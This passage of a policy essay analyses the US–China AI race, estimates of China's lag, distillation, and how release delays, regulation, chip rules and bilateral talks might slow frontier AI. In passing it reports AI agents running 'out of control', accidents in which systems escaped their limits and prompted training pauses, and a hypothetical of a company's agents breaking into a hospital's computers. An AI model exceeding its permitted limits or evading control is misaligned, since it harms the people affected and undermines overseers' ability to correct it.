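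The true gap may also be longer than seven months because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Speakers from China's AI industry suspect that the United States has such a hidden lead, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Gradient Flow finds a large American advantage in coding agents that doesn't appear to be shrinking. But according to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, coding is the area where China is closest. The disagreement matters because a model that can write software by itself could help build its successor or attack other computers.

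ChinaTalk also considers how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American work. Chinese companies use distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers. They can also copy methods that American companies have already proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training data much more cheaply. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

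ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. If past trends hold, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of these months, which leaves a gap close to what Epoch observed. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it did not draw on the leaders' work.

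The match with Epoch's figure is weaker support than it seems, because a ten-month advantage from computing power and three months of distillation would fit the observed gap just as well. ChinaTalk's headline figures also omit two of its author's adjustments. He adds about two months for unreleased American models and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, which together would put the unaided gap above 15 months.

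### What a slowdown would do to the lead

These two estimates suggest how long a complete American halt could last before China took the lead. Chinese companies would catch up after about seven months by copying what already existed. They would take the lead then if they could improve on it at once, but could not do so until month 13 or 14 of the halt if further progress depended on computing power.

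The measures under discussion are much milder than a halt. Lifland estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days for each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is about half the smallest gap Epoch has recorded.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what companies use to develop their models, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Halving computing power therefore reduces progress by much less than half.

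If a 16-fold computing advantage gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds roughly 3.25 months. An American industry that gave up half its computing power would keep an 8-fold advantage and a lead of about 9.75 months before any distillation. The table shows the lead in months, depending on how much distillation recovers.

| Computing power given up | No distillation | Distillation recovers half the lead | Distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
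|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

By this estimate, American companies could give up half their computing power and stay ahead, but they might lose their whole lead if they gave up three quarters.

Limiting automated research could cut further into a company's lead. If AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that stopped using it for research would progress about half as fast. If a rival kept up its pace, the company would lose about one month of its lead every two months, so a seven-month lead would last about 14 months.

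In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer to test it. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and a Chinese company matches it on 1 October, seven months after the release. Now suppose the American company waits until 1 September instead. If the Chinese company needs no help from the American model, it still matches it on 1 October, and the gap between releases shrinks to one month. If the Chinese company depends heavily on drafting, it has nothing to copy until September and may do better working alone, which ChinaTalk estimates would take until about mid-February. It would then match the American model more than 13 months after that model was finished, instead of nine.

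ChinaTalk therefore expects that longer delays before release would preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. But as it acknowledges, such delays don't slow the growth of AI's abilities, so they aren't a form of pacing. They would do little about an accident inside a company already using the model. They would also give spies more time to steal a model before anyone outside the company had seen it.

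The weakest part of the analysis is its estimate of how much China depends on American work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* offers a different explanation for China's speed, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes a strong model and its domestic rivals build on it. To the extent this is true, an American delay would slow Chinese companies less.

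Ideas can also spread without a release. Epoch AI notes that academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months despite having little public information. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own once they knew one was possible.

Distillation may be getting harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, leaving more room for pacing. But holding models back would then do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would already be learning little from them.

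### Whether any lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead of China and would then feel more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, this reasoning can justify putting off regulation indefinitely.

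She argues that anxiety about China has little to do with measured ability, because people respond to impressive facts about China without asking whether they affect the most advanced models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, despite worries that Chinese researchers are going home.

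An official could reply that it's reasonable not to specify how large a lead would be enough, because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. A seven-month lead may be plenty if researchers need three months, but useless if they need five years. But the same uncertainty means officials can't say that a lead is too small. They could make their argument testable by saying in advance what they would do with a 12-month lead, which the chip controls of 2026 may soon give them.

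Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the argument on national security grounds. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation and that going faster makes a country safer. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he thinks it is foolish to give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage.

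Abiri's case is strongest on the cost of ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of safety testing at about a thousandth of the cost of training. Under the rule that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, using a thousandth of that power for tests would shorten a company's lead by a few hours, plus any time it spent waiting for the results. The argument that rivalry rules out all regulation therefore fails, though this reasoning does not extend to a long moratorium.

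His point that leads are short-lived is also a reason not to delay, since a few months could be enough to lose an advantage that lasts only months. The American lead is also more durable than he suggests. Chinese companies catch up with each American model, but by then American companies usually have a better one.

A few months' lead can also help with defence. If an American model can find serious software flaws and China's best model will match it seven months later, American companies have seven months to fix those flaws. Bessent similarly argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

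In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that a commanding lead for democracies would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. But Anthropic sells AI in the markets where it wants China held back, and a larger lead would also help it carry out its own policy of pacing.

The value of a lead also depends on whether the winner takes everything. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that this is unlikely because AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. In one popular coding tool, the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. This suggests that second place in the market for ordinary AI products is quite safe. It is weaker evidence about a system that could rapidly improve itself, the case people fear most.

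### How the debate looks from China

Several Chinese commentators regard pacing as another way to contain China. Qi quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who says American companies grew nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," he says. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

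Ma's prediction was partly wrong, because Anthropic delayed its next model that autumn. But the charge of containment has a real basis. In the same essay where he asked companies to slow down, Amodei asked the American government to tighten chip controls on China and stop Chinese distillation. He says these measures make a safe slowdown possible. From Beijing's perspective, the plan lets American companies slow down at their own pace while American law forces China to slow down. In the game with a one-sided sanction, this corresponds to player A offering to restrain itself only after weakening player B.

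Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate by warning that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper the global governance of AI. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the experts it chooses to quote are better evidence of which arguments the authorities find acceptable than of what Chinese researchers privately think. A Shanghai investor's online post, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

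Chinese scientists who advise on AI policy made a more substantial objection at a forum in Hong Kong in December. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory accident reporting have not stopped progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed with Amodei that AI had begun to improve itself, but preferred monitoring models to slowing their development.

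These views support the American officials' assumption that China would not join a general slowdown. They also suggest that China might accept rules for systems that escape their limits, which would cover the accidents that made OpenAI and Anthropic pause. In November, Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would not require either side to give up speed in general.

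### What governments have done

Trump's government has restrained AI companies more than his speeches suggest. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House so much that it created what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". Fear of a specific danger thus prompted restrictions that general calls for caution had not. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

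Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Rivalry with China has been the main argument for stopping such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters warned of losing the arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which suggests the argument is less persuasive than its frequent use implies.

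In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Days earlier, the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later. Worry about falling behind American and Chinese companies contributed to the delay, as did unfinished technical standards.

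Since July 2026, China has regulated chatbots that behave like human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some customised humanlike agents because of the rules. The Chinese government is evidently willing to make its AI companies give up products, at least when this doesn't weaken its position in the competition with the United States.

| Measure | Binding? | What it requires | Does it slow the most capable models? |
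|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Safety plans and incident reports | Barely |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment | A little |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Yes | Limits on companion chatbots | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
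| US rule on rented computing power | Yes | Licences for large overseas rentals to Chinese companies | Yes, Chinese ones |

The measure most likely to slow frontier AI is the one in the last row, which restricts a rival. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, especially South-East Asia. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires a licence for any overseas datacentre that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Such rentals provide a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

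The effect could be substantial. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, a Beijing company that usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. But the six months of extra lead in ChinaTalk's title look optimistic. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing a third of its computing power sets a developer back only about two months. To gain six, the United States would also have to prevent much of the growth in China's rentals. The rule might also push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said 2027 would be critical in showing whether China's own chips could sustain long training runs.

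American chip policy also shows that officials do not always put keeping the lead first. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under licence. Trump suggested in November that sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, and he had put off tougher limits before the summit, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule on rentals. If losing the lead were as dangerous as officials say when they oppose safety rules, these sales would be hard to justify. China has also made a sacrifice by in effect blocking H200 imports, Mint reports, because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. It did so to depend less on the United States, not in response to a norm of restraint.

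Both governments also continue to invest in military AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, far more than either country has committed to limiting them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss the dangers they share. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). After President Xi's state visit that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

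Such a channel would be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and officials in Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack. Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

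Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two sides scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

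Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be progress, because each government could learn how seriously the other takes the danger. But the American rule on rented computing power took effect the day the presidents met, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. The governments are willing to cooperate against accidents that could hurt them both, while competing over the chips that determine who leads.

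### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the previous examples, governments declined to restrain companies. Early in 2026 the American government punished a company for restraining itself.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. The contract's terms forbade using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then insisted that its AI suppliers allow all lawful uses. It said it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do.

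Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened both to exclude the company from defence work as a security risk and to invoke a law that could force it to supply the military. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks.

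Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but free to work with other agencies. By September, relations with the White House had improved enough for Anthropic to sign the accord, and the company listed its shares in November.

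The dispute shows that a state can add a penalty to the ordinary cost of restraint. Losing the contract mattered little to a company whose sales were then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much greater threat because it could also drive away defence contractors who used Claude. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions might cost it billions of dollars. In the algebra of the first section, a penalty *P* for holding back has the same effect as a larger *R*. With the penalty, a company proceeds unless *V* + *R* + *P* is less than *C* + *S*, so a norm has to be stronger to restrain it.

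Anthropic held out anyway, and the norm brought it some benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI faced so much criticism that it added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its own agreement. An American company could also ask a judge to restrain the government, which a Chinese company in the same position could hardly do. But the penalty might deter a smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts.

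The restraint at issue was narrower than slowing AI development. Anthropic kept building more powerful models and had no objection to most military work. It opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because it considered current AI too unreliable for them, and it had offered to help the department improve that reliability. There is also no sign that the government has punished a company for training its models more slowly. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September, Bessent complained that the laboratories had let their agents run out of control.
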